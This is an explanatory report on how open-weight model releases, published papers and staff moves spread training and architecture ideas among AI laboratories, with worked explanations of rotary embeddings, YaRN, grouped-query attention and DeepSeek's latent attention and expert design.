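# Open-weight models as a source of research ideas for closed AI laboratories

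## What open-weight releases disclose and how ideas travel between laboratories

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights secret, usually along with the methods, and people can use the model only through the maker's products or paid interface. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on closed models. Their makers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) are frontier laboratories, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day.

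Companies that release weights tend to publish some account of how they trained the models. A closed laboratory can read that account, try the method and never disclose that it did. It is hard to establish how often this happens because closed laboratories don't publish comparable accounts.

Open releases came before closed ones. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, recounts that the image-recognition network AlexNet was released with its weights in 2012, as was OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, released it nine months later, and then kept GPT-3 closed. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracked in 2026, 51% were open in some way. With rare exceptions, the largest and best of the open models were Chinese.

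### How a language model is built

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, its builders start from random weights, run enormous amounts of text through the network, and adjust the weights after each batch to make the actual next tokens a little more probable. The resulting model can continue any text but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

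In post-training, trainers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and training adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Models also learn at this stage to reason at length before they answer.

Attention lets each token use information from the tokens before it. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and averages the corresponding values using those shares as weights. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of a key and softmax is the function that produces the shares.

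The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as a model generates text, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. In GPT-3, each of the 96 layers stored a key and a value of 12,288 numbers each for every token. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 4.7 megabytes per token, or nearly 10 gigabytes for the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could read at once. The cache limits how many users one chip can serve, so engineers work hard to shrink it.

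Mixture of experts, or MoE, saves computation rather than cache. Designers split parts of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can then have far more weights than it uses for any one token, though all of them must still be in memory.

### What a release makes public

To run a downloaded model, a user has to know its architecture, including the number of layers, the form of attention and the number of experts the router chooses from. An open-weight release therefore discloses the architecture even if the maker doesn't describe it, and anyone can check any description the maker gives against the file. Many makers also publish a technical report on matters the file can't show, such as the training algorithm, the order of the training stages and the size of the run.

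Laboratories that release open-weight models almost always keep their training data and failed experiments private, along with much of their training code. The failed experiments may be the most expensive part. In Rethink Priorities' 2022 study *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the researcher Ben Cottier estimated that the computation for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that the computation for the whole project, including trial and error, cost about $49 million. He converted between the two with a rough multiplier based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion, so the ratio is uncertain. Still, a report that describes the recipe that worked saves its readers much of the trial and error.

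A paper without weights discloses much less. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture and its hyperparameters (the settings engineers choose before training) but released no weights, so readers had to trust the results or spend millions checking them. With the weights, a rival's engineers can test for themselves whether, for instance, a smaller cache reduces accuracy on the tasks they care about.

A fully open-source release includes the training data, the code and often checkpoints (snapshots of the model at successive stages of training) as well as the weights, so that others can rerun the whole process. The best-known open-weight companies disclose much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. Two open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged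 30, which is below the mean for all 13 companies, open and closed.

A release can score low on transparency and still spread useful ideas. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, points out that DeepSeek kept its high-quality dataset obscure but described GRPO, a reinforcement-learning technique suited to teaching reasoning, clearly enough for others to adopt it easily. Licences matter less here than one might expect, because they govern use of the weights, and a reader can build a method from the report without the weights. Lawyers also haven't settled whether copyright covers weights at all.

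### The routes

Ideas leave a laboratory in several ways, and the same idea often takes more than one of them:

1. The laboratory publishes a report or paper, and others read it.
2. Outsiders inspect the published weights and measure what the design can do.
3. Another team replicates the work by training its own model to the same design.
4. Researchers change employer and take what they know with them.
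5. Researchers at different laboratories talk to each other.
6. A laboratory trains its model on the outputs of someone else's, which is distillation.
7. Word gets out that something is possible. Rivals who know that a result exists will pay to look for the way to it, even without any details.

In an early attempt to classify such routes, Cottier traced how other organisations obtained models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. He used four categories. In open publication, the developers release what they built. In replication, another team trains an identical architecture from scratch and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. In incremental research, a team makes a small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. In multiple discovery, two teams reach the same result independently.

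DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months. The first deliberate copy that Cottier counted as successful, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months, and he later noted that it was very likely much worse than GPT-3. In between, he counted nine models of GPT-3's class, all products of incremental research. Teams that could afford to copy GPT-3 mostly preferred to build a slightly different model they could call their own.

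The main constraint was computing power, followed by a shortage of engineers who knew how to train at that scale. Lack of technical insight held hardly anyone back, because most of it was public. DeepMind and Google were exceptions. They already had the chips and the people, but weren't convinced that scaling up a plain language model would be worthwhile. Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3's release moved both of them forward by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He ranked publicity first among the factors that sped up the spread. The GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI had deliberately made dull, drew little attention. Interest rose sharply about seven weeks later, when early users posted demonstrations of the model writing software. This is evidence against the view that ideas travel mainly through technical detail.

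Cottier doubted that open releases helped the leading developers much. The open copies of GPT-3 arrived two years late, when DeepMind and Google already had better models. He was 90% confident that training code published after such a delay would speed up the top developers by no more than a month. He thought code would be significant if it contained major efficiency improvements that were new even to a top developer, but he had seen no strong evidence of that in his cases.

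In 2022 open models were late copies of closed ones, and the exception, an open model that introduced new methods, was hypothetical. Since then DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have published their own efficiency methods, in models much closer to the frontier, so the exception is now the interesting case.

Cottier also set aside espionage and leaks by staff because they didn't seem to have played a part so far, but he suspected that information passed between peers at different laboratories. For example, a February 2020 magazine article seems to refer to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or to early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models what happens when laboratories hold weights back, suggests that future research treat leakage, theft, independent development and release by foreign laboratories as separate channels, each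 with its own probability over time.

### People who change employer

Of the ways ideas travel between laboratories, hiring is the one researchers have the most data on. It matters because much of what a training team knows never gets written down. Several of Anthropic's founders, for example, co-wrote the GPT-3 paper at OpenAI and knew firsthand how the work had been done.

Economists have studied "learning by hiring" for decades. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) summarises their findings that firms acquire know-how by recruiting engineers from more knowledgeable employers, and that legal restrictions on changing jobs affect how much they can absorb. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to map the movement of AI workers among some 16,000 American firms.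 Firms became more productive when they hired from companies that had invested in AI, and the gain was two to three times as large as that from hiring ordinary IT staff. But recruits brought little benefit unless their previous employer had few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments. The sample covers American firms in general, so the study supports the mechanism but gives little indication of how strong it is among a handful of frontier laboratories.

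Those laboratories hire each other's staff. Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports an analysis by the firm Zeki Data of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 60% went straight to one of three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. One of them was Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Google's Gemini models and moved to OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem that hires from the same small pool.

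Companies try to limit the spread of ideas through hiring. Fortune (2025) mentions strict noncompetes, which bar employees from joining a rival for a time. Apple is suing OpenAI over recruitment, alleging that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires. If this is true, ideas can move between companies before anyone changes jobs.

Publication and hiring also affect each other. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar researchers whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Researchers who can't publish lose that signal to employers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had imposed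 a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and Zeki's founder told Nolan that the laboratory's talent flows worsened at about the same time. Departing staff also had other reasons, including pay, morale and shares in companies about to go public. But it's at least plausible that withholding papers drives out some of the people who wrote them.

These figures do not show which techniques researchers took with them. But because researchers move between laboratories, a closed laboratory that uses a method published by an open one may have learned it from a new hire rather than from the publication.

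### Why adoption is hard to see

If a closed laboratory adopts a published method, outsiders may not be able to detect it. A smaller key-value cache might lower the price of processing long documents, but so might cheaper chips or a thinner profit margin. A customer could not tell from the product that the laboratory had used a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights during training. Blankvoort offers the number of research papers that mention GRPO as a rough measure of its uptake, but this count misses use by laboratories that publish nothing.

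Companies have also become less forthcoming. In 2022, Cottier gave 70% odds that the three leading developers would publish less, and he was right. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a year later, omitted even the model's size. The average score in the index by Wan and colleagues fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least. Companies withhold their techniques because publishing them would show competitors what works. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a 2026 analysis of how developers with small budgets catch up, assumes that progress in algorithms benefits everyone. It acknowledges that this is a simplification, because firms may keep innovations to themselves, and that catching up could then slow substantially.

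Claims about what closed laboratories use vary in how well they are supported. The strongest evidence is disclosure, when a laboratory itself says in a paper, model card or post that it adopted an idea. For example, OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, lists rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order that Chinese researchers had published in 2021. That disclosure does not cover OpenAI's closed models.

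Journalists and analysts report adoption when they learn of it from sources. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of DeepMind's Gopher paper, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" to scale up. The value of such a report depends on its source, and Irving was a named insider with direct knowledge.

Adoption is inferred when outsiders deduce it from prices, speed, timing or behaviour. Cottier noted that nobody publicised a model of GPT-3's class until a year after GPT-3, and that a year is more than enough time to build one, so he concluded that the later projects probably started in response. The argument is reasonable, but one secret project that started earlier would weaken it.

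Every grade of evidence short of disclosure has to allow for independent discovery, in which two laboratories reach the same idea separately. Gopher is a good test case because DeepMind seems to have been developing its predecessors before OpenAI announced GPT-3. Cottier weighed this against Irving's remark and decided that independent discovery hadn't played a significant part, though he was less sure of this than of his other findings. DeepMind published the Gopher paper 12 months after it finished training the model, and Cottier guessed that OpenAI held GPT-3 back for about seven. Publication dates therefore don't settle who had an idea first, and a closed laboratory that seems to follow an open one may have had the idea earlier without publishing it.

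Two teams may well arrive at the same general idea independently, but they will rarely choose the same arbitrary settings, so matching settings are the best evidence that one team copied the other. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that tried to reproduce GPT-3, said it took its hyperparameters from OpenAI's paper because it couldn't afford to search for its own. Closed laboratories don't publish their settings, so outsiders can seldom make this comparison for the companies where it would be most informative.

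## gpt-oss: the outside techniques OpenAI says it used

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one has about 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture part by part and cites a source for almost every one. In *gpt-oss*, an Interconnects newsletter post from the day of the release, Nathan Lambert judged that OpenAI had revealed far more of its technical stack than in any earlier release.

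OpenAI disclosed that it used these techniques, and outsiders can check most of them against the weights. FlashAttention is an exception because it is a way of doing the arithmetic and leaves no trace in the weights, so the only evidence that OpenAI used it is the company's own statement.

| Component | What it does | Origin | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) | Encode word order by rotating queries and keys | Zhuiyi Technology, China, 2021 | Company paper |
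| YaRN | Stretches RoPE to longer texts | Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, 2023 | Work on open-weight models |
| Grouped-query attention | Shrinks the key-value cache | Google, 2019 and 2023 | Google papers |
| SwiGLU | Scales signals up or down inside each expert | Google, 2020 | Google paper |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers passing between layers at a steady size | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich, 2019 | Academic paper |
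| Attention-sink bias | Lets an attention head ignore every token | A personal blog post, and a paper from MIT, Meta and Carnegie Mellon, 2023 | Academic work on open-weight models |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | Stanford and the University at Buffalo, 2022 | Academic paper |

Noam Shazeer, then at Google, was the sole author of the SwiGLU paper and of the 2019 paper that grouped-query attention builds on. He also co-wrote the 2017 paper that OpenAI cites for mixture of experts. OpenAI was using his published ideas well before it hired him in 2026.

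One part of the gpt-oss design is OpenAI's own. Half of the layers see only the most recent 128 tokens, and the other half see the whole text. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who compared the designs in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, associated such sliding windows with a 2020 model called Longformer and with the French company Mistral, which made them popular. He then found the same alternating pattern, which OpenAI had taken from its own earlier work, in the GPT-3 paper. Without the model card, an outsider might well have thought OpenAI had borrowed this pattern.

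### Rotary position embeddings

Attention takes no account of word order. Shuffling the earlier tokens would not change how well each key matches the query, so the weighted average would be the same. The early GPT models therefore learned a list of numbers for each position and added it to the token's own numbers. If such a model was trained only up to position 2,048, it has nothing to add at position 2,049.

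Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed rotating the queries and keys instead. Take a head whose queries and keys are 64 numbers long, as in gpt-oss, and split each list into 32 pairs. Treat a pair as a point on a plane, or equivalently as one complex number. For a token at position m, rotate the query's pair by the angle mθ, where θ is a fixed speed for that pair. For a token at position n, rotate the key's pair by nθ. In complex notation:

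q′ = q·e^(imθ) and k′ = k·e^(inθ)

Attention compares a query with a key by taking their dot product. For one pair, that is the real part of q′ times the complex conjugate of k′. Conjugation reverses the direction of the key's rotation, so the angles subtract:

Re(q′·k̄′) = Re(q·k̄·e^(i(m−n)θ))

The positions m and n now appear only as the difference m−n, because turning two arrows by the same angle leaves the angle between them unchanged. The full score is the sum over all 32 pairs, so it too depends on position only through m−n. Positions 10 and 7, for example, affect the score in the same way as positions 1,010 and 1,007. Because a key's rotation depends only on its own position, the model can rotate each key once and keep the result in the key-value cache.

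The pairs turn at different speeds. Pair j, counting from 0, turns θ = b^(−2j/d) radians per token, where d is the length of the query and b is a constant that Su's team set to 10,000 and OpenAI set to 150,000. The first pair turns one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a circle in a little over six tokens, while the last pair in gpt-oss would need about 650,000. The model can use the fast pairs to distinguish neighbouring words and the slow pairs to distinguish nearby text from distant text.

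Speech researchers applied the idea within three months, in *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021). *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls rotary position embedding a core component of models for language, images and 3D.

### Stretching the context from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens

A model with rotary embeddings still fails on texts much longer than those it trained on. If training stopped at 4,096 tokens, the pairs of dimensions that rotate slowly never completed a circle, and a longer text turns them to angles that did not occur in training. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) also points out that such a pair gives every distance a unique angle, so the network can work out absolute positions by using the first token as an anchor. The rotary formula depends only on the distance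 between tokens, but a trained network may have learned to use absolute positions as well.

OpenAI's card gives the maximum length, 131,072 tokens, but not the starting length, which is in the published configuration file. SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm, lists the file's settings, including an original length of 4,096 and a stretch factor of 32. Oakland University's *GPT-OSS*, a lecture that walks through the model's code, reproduces the remaining constants. With these numbers, a reader can follow how the method is developed step by step.

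Position interpolation, the simplest approach, divides every position by 32. Token 131,072 then gets the angle that token 4,096 used to have, so every angle stays within the range used in training, and the model needs only a little further training to adjust. But the fastest-turning pair now turns less than two degrees between neighbouring tokens instead of 57, which makes the model worse at distinguishing the order of nearby words. Peng and colleagues reported that earlier attempts extended the context by a factor of about eight before the output got worse.

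Frequency-aware scaling keeps the fastest pair's speed unchanged, makes the slowest turn 32 times more slowly, and slows the others by amounts in between. This is the same as replacing the constant b with b·s^(d/(d−2)), where s is the stretch factor. With gpt-oss's numbers, b would rise from 150,000 to about 5.4 million. The method's inventor called it "NTK-aware", after the neural tangent kernel, a theory that predicts networks will struggle to learn fine detail from slowly changing inputs.

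Frequency-aware scaling has trouble with pairs in the middle of the range. In gpt-oss, the 21st pair turns through about 40% of a circle in 4,096 tokens. The method would slow it only ninefold, so by token 131,072 it would have made more than a full turn, mostly through angles new to the network. Peng and colleagues found that the method did better than position interpolation on models without further training but worse after further training. Users also had to find the best value of b by trial and error.

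The next version, "NTK-by-parts", treats the pairs according to how many circles they complete within the original length. In gpt-oss:

1. Nine pairs complete a circle in under 128 tokens, which is more than 32 circles in 4,096 tokens. They keep their speed, which preserves the order of nearby words.
2. Fourteen pairs need more than 4,096 tokens for one circle. They slow down by the full factor of 32, so they never reach a new angle.
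3. The nine pairs between these limits get a blend of the old speed and the slowed one, with a share that changes gradually from pair to pair.

YaRN also corrects for attention spreading too thinly across 32 times as many tokens. It multiplies every query and key by 0.1·ln(s) + 1, which is 1.347 for a factor of 32, so each score grows by a factor of about 1.8. This widens the gaps between scores, and softmax turns wider gaps into more concentrated attention. Peng and colleagues found the formula by fitting it to Meta's LLaMA models. The correction adds no computation when the model runs, because the program computes the rotations in advance anyway.

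The YaRN researchers tested their method on Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model family, extending the context window from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens, as OpenAI later did. They trained the 7-billion-weight model for 400 steps at a factor of 16, then for 200 more at a factor of 32, on passages of no more than 64,000 tokens. They then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, on ten very long mathematical documents. At the full length the model scored 2.37, while the version extended only 16-fold scored above 10. The work took 384 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, compared with the 6,400 Meta had used to extend Code Llama to about 100,000 tokens by the frequency-aware method. The extended model did slightly worse on short questions. For example, its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 43.8 to 41.7.

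### How YaRN reached OpenAI

The method began with hobbyists who ran LLaMA at home and, in the summer of 2023, wanted it to read more than its limit of about 2,000 tokens. Someone using the name kaiokendev described position interpolation on a personal site at about the same time as researchers at Meta wrote a paper on it. A user called bloc97 then posted the frequency-aware version in a Reddit forum for people running LLaMA on their own machines. Another user, emozilla, posted a variant that adjusts the stretch factor as the text grows. The by-parts version first appeared as a proposed change to a code repository.

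The YaRN paper followed in September 2023 and cites all of these posts. Its contact addresses are bloc and emozilla at Nous Research, a company that builds open models, so its first two authors almost certainly wrote the Reddit posts.

Peng and colleagues recorded that, before their paper came out, Code Llama had adopted frequency-aware scaling under another name and Alibaba's Qwen 7B had used emozilla's variant. DeepSeek adopted YaRN itself. The evidence is in the code of vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, where the rotary class for DeepSeek models is described as "extended with YaRN method" and credited to Peng and colleagues. This is good evidence because vLLM has to reproduce a model's mathematics exactly, even though it comes from vLLM's developers and not from DeepSeek.

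Not every Chinese model was trained with YaRN. According to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 do not have it built in, while the American open model Olmo 3 trained with it from the start, at a scaling factor of eight.

OpenAI cited the paper by Peng and colleagues. The model card doesn't indicate that the Chinese models played a part, though their success may have reassured OpenAI's engineers. The constants are further evidence that OpenAI drew on the paper. Peng and colleagues advised tuning the two limits of the by-parts method for each family of models, and suggested 1 and 32 for LLaMA. OpenAI's configuration uses the same values and the LLaMA formula for the attention correction. OpenAI chose its own value of b but otherwise followed the paper.

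Closed laboratories may not have needed the Reddit posts on LLaMA to build long-context models. Anthropic was already offering a version of Claude with a 100,000-token context in May 2023, before those posts appeared, and has not said how it did so. OpenAI may also have had its own method. The card shows that OpenAI judged the public method good enough to ship in 2025.

### Grouped-query attention

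A layer runs attention many times in parallel, and each copy, called a head, has its own queries, keys and values. gpt-oss has 64 query heads per layer, and each query, key and value is a list of 64 numbers. In the standard design every query head has its own key head and value head, so each layer would store 2 × 64 × 64 = 8,192 numbers per token in the key-value cache.

Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one key head and one value head. gpt-oss has eight key-value heads, each serving eight query heads. Its key-value cache therefore needs 2 × 8 × 64 = 1,024 numbers per token and layer, one eighth of what it would need if every query head had its own key and value heads. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) describes the design as a range from ordinary attention, with as many key-value heads as query heads, to multi-query attention, Shazeer's 2019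 proposal, with only one. Each query head keeps its own queries, so it can still attend differently from the others in its group.

At its full context length of 131,072 tokens, gpt-oss-120b needs this saving to fit on one chip. With two bytes per number, the cache for its 36 layers would take about 77 gigabytes in the standard design. Sharing keys and values cuts this to just under 10, and because half the layers need only the last 128 tokens, the real figure is about 5. The weights take about 65 gigabytes, and OpenAI wanted the model to run on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

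Raschka cites experiments in the original Google paper and in Meta's Llama 2 paper that found almost no loss of quality from the sharing. Llama 2, an open-weight model, contributed a large-scale test of Google's idea. gpt-oss doesn't use DeepSeek's latent attention, a different way to shrink the cache.

### The smaller parts

Softmax makes the attention weights in a head add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Trained models put the unwanted weight on a token where it does little harm, usually the first. Researchers call this token an attention sink. In gpt-oss, half the layers can no longer use the first token this way once their 128-token window has moved past it, as *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) explains.

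OpenAI's solution is a learned number for each head, here called c, in the denominator of the softmax. If z₁ to zₙ are the scores for the earlier tokens, the share for token j is:

exp(zⱼ) / (exp(c) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The shares can now add up to less than one, and a head with a large c can ignore the text almost entirely. OpenAI cited two sources for this. Evan Miller argued in a 2023 blog post for adding 1 to the denominator, which is the same formula with c fixed at zero. The other source is a paper from MIT, Meta and Carnegie Mellon on attention sinks in Llama 2 and other open-weight models. Its method always keeps the first few tokens available to the model's attention.

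SwiGLU is used in the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. It computes two lists of numbers from its input, passes one through a smooth curve, and multiplies the two together, so one list controls how much of the other gets through. OpenAI called its implementation "unconventional". The code limits values to between minus seven and seven and adds one to the second list before multiplying. RMSNorm divides a list of numbers by the square root of the average of their squares. The older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean, which takes more computation and, in practice, has little benefit. FlashAttention gives the same answer as ordinary attention but processes the table of scores in blocks small enough to fit in the chip's fastest memory.

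None of these techniques was unusual by 2025. Raschka saw nothing novel at first glance and noted that gpt-oss-20b closely resembled a Qwen3 model from three months earlier. He guessed that laboratories converge partly because they hire each other's staff, but called this pure speculation. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) refers to SwiGLU, grouped-query attention, RMSNorm and rotary embeddings as "the modern architecture".

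### What gpt-oss reveals about OpenAI's closed models

gpt-oss is itself an open release, and OpenAI has not said that o3 or GPT-5 share its architecture. There are reasons to expect some overlap. In OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the company wrote that it had trained the models with its "most advanced pre-training and post-training techniques". The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, extends the one in GPT-4o, and the reinforcement learning resembles o3's.

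There are also reasons to expect gpt-oss to differ from OpenAI's closed models. Before the launch, OpenAI arranged for more than a dozen platforms and software projects to support gpt-oss, which is easier when a model uses standard parts. A company with a better private method would also have had good reason to leave it out. Lambert described gpt-oss as proof of how far "basic, community standard architectures" can go, but that description would also fit a model designed to reveal no private methods.

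The sink bias and unusual SwiGLU in gpt-oss are slight evidence of overlap with OpenAI's closed models. According to Hugging Face's *GptOss*, the documentation for a popular library of model code, one standard attention routine can't run gpt-oss at all because of the sink bias. A team assembling a model purely from public parts for outsiders' convenience would probably have left out both features, which look more like habits from in-house training. Still, we can only infer that OpenAI's closed models use any of the seven techniques.

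The card also contains little about the subjects where OpenAI was ahead. OpenAI released no training data, training code or base model (the version before post-training), and it didn't name the optimizer. The card covers the reinforcement learning in a few sentences.

There is firmer evidence from Google on rotary embeddings. Peng and colleagues list PaLM, which Google described in a 2022 paper and never released, among the models trained with them. Google had therefore used a Chinese company's idea in a closed model within about a year of its publication, and had disclosed doing so. PaLM came a year before Llama, the open-weight model that Raschka credits with making the technique common.

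Most of the seven techniques OpenAI borrowed could have been published even if no company had ever released model weights, including grouped-query attention and SwiGLU from Google and RMSNorm and FlashAttention from university teams. The other two, YaRN and the research on attention sinks, required access to the inside of a trained model, which customers of a closed model don't have. YaRN's inventors had to change the rotation speeds in a model someone else had paid to train and see how its predictions changed, and the attention-sink research required the network's attention scores. OpenAI could not have picked up these two techniques in the same form if Meta and others had not released their models first.

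## DeepSeek's latent attention and mixture-of-experts design

OpenAI's gpt-oss does not use multi-head latent attention, a much-discussed public method that compresses the key-value cache. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method with its open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 and used it again in DeepSeek-V3 that December. V3's technical report (DeepSeek, 2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights that uses 37 billion of them for each token. On the company's own tests, V3 roughly matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in general knowledge and beat both at competition mathematics, but it solved 42% of the tasks that involved fixing real software, compared with Claude's 51%. The report gives dimensions, formulas and training settings in enough detail for a rival to rebuild the architecture.

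### What latent attention compresses

Each layer of V3 represents a token as a list of 7,168 numbers, called h. Ordinary attention would multiply h by fixed matrices to get a key and a value for each of 128 heads. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, so in every layer a token would have 16,384 numbers for its keys and another 16,384 for its values.

V3 gets there in two stages:

c = D·h, which has 512 numbers

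k = K·c and v = V·c, which have 16,384 numbers each

Training adjusts the matrices D, K and V together with the rest of the network. The model caches only the latent vector c because it can compute every head's key and value from c.

If the program expanded every stored c into full keys and values for each new token, it would save memory and waste a great deal of computation. A little algebra avoids this. For one head with query q, the score against an earlier token is

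q·(K·c) = (Kᵀ·q)·c

The right-hand side shrinks the one new query to 512 numbers and compares it with the stored latents directly, so the program doesn't have to expand thousands of keys. Likewise, the average of the expanded values equals the expansion of the averaged latents, so the values need only one expansion, at the end. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) explains that engineers can merge K and V into neighbouring matrices before the model runs, so the model never computes the full keys and values.

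### Why rotary embeddings need a separate key

Rotary embeddings spoil this shortcut. They put a rotation R between the query and the expanded key, and the angle depends on the distance between the two tokens:

q·R(K·c) = (Kᵀ·Rᵀ·q)·c

The shrunken query now differs for every earlier token, because each is at a different distance, so the program would have to compute it thousands of times instead of once. In ordinary attention the model rotates each key once and caches the result, but here the cache holds no full key to rotate.

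DeepSeek therefore took the rotation out of the main key and gave it a small key of its own. The model computes this key, which has 64 numbers, directly from h, rotates it according to the token's position and caches it. All 128 heads share it, though each head has its own 64-number query to compare with it. A head's score is the sum of the two comparisons:

(q·k + q′·k′) / √(128 + 64)

Here q and k are the unrotated query and key, and q′ and k′ are the small rotated ones. The cache holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer.

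Rotary position encoding applies only to the small key, so only that key needs adjusting for long texts. DeepSeek reports that it applied YaRN to this key alone, with the YaRN paper's limits of 1 and 32, and lengthened the context from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 128,000 in two stages of 1,000 training steps. Because DeepSeek disclosed this itself, it is better evidence of borrowing than the credit in vLLM's code.

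### How much memory it saves

The table gives the cache size for V3's 61 layers at two bytes per number. DeepSeek built only the version in the last row. The grouped-query row assumes eight key-value heads, as in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

| Form of attention | Numbers cached per token and layer | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 128 key-value heads | 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 | 512 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 key-value heads | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 | 32 GB |
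| Latent | 512 + 64 = 576 | 9 GB |

*Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the same sizes in bytes and puts V3's saving at 57-fold compared with full attention, which most makers of large models had already abandoned. The saving is about 3.6-fold compared with grouped-query attention in which each key-value head serves 16 query heads. That is twice as many as in gpt-oss and might have reduced accuracy somewhat.

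*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for hardware engineers, compares cache sizes across whole models. V3 caches about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. Part of that gap comes from layer count rather than latent attention, since V3 has 61 layers, Qwen 80 and Llama 126.

The cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text under both grouped-query and latent attention, as *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) points out. At a million tokens, V3's design would need about 70 gigabytes of cache for a single user, most of the memory on an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100.

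In DeepSeek's tests for V2, as Raschka describes them, latent attention did slightly better than full attention, even though compression normally loses information. Grouped-query attention did worse than full attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu find latent attention's gain surprising and suspect that it comes from the separate rotary key, which changes how the model handles position. DeepSeek published no test of that key on its own, so their explanation can't be checked from the report. Raschka also wanted a comparison of cache sizes between the grouped-query and latent versions, without which it is hard to say how much better latent attention is for the same memory.

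In a later comparison, Raschka judged latent attention more complicated to build and serve than grouped-query attention, but often the better choice for very large models handling very long texts. Some of the confidence in latent attention comes from other companies' training runs, such as that of China's Moonshot AI, which reused V3's design in its Kimi K2 model.

### Many small experts and one shared one

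DeepSeek introduced latent attention, but V3's mixture-of-experts design extends Google's work. GShard and Switch Transformer, both from Google, had adapted the expert layer from Shazeer's 2017 paper to the transformer, the attention-based network behind today's language models. GShard routes each token to two experts, and Switch Transformer routes it to one.

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng et al., 2024) identified two weaknesses in existing mixture-of-experts models. These models often had only 8 or 16 experts, so each expert had to cover unrelated subjects. Every expert also needed some common knowledge, so each one used some of its weights to learn the same things.

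Dai and colleagues' first change was to split the experts into smaller ones. If a layer has 16 experts and the router picks two, there are 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four and the router picks eight of the resulting 64, the computation stays the same but the number of possible combinations rises to about 4.4 billion. Their second change was to set aside a shared expert that processes every token and can hold common knowledge. They credited the prototype of the shared expert to a 2022 paper on DeepSpeed-MoE, a Microsoft system whose designers had arrived at it for engineering reasons.

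DeepSeek tested the design on small models, each trained on the same 100 billion tokens. When the two designs had the same number of total weights and the same number of active weights, GShard reached a loss of 1.867 on a standard text collection and DeepSeekMoE reached 1.808, where lower is better. GShard needed experts one and a half times as large to match that loss. A dense model, in which every weight is used for every token, reached 1.806 but required nearly six times as much computation as DeepSeekMoE.

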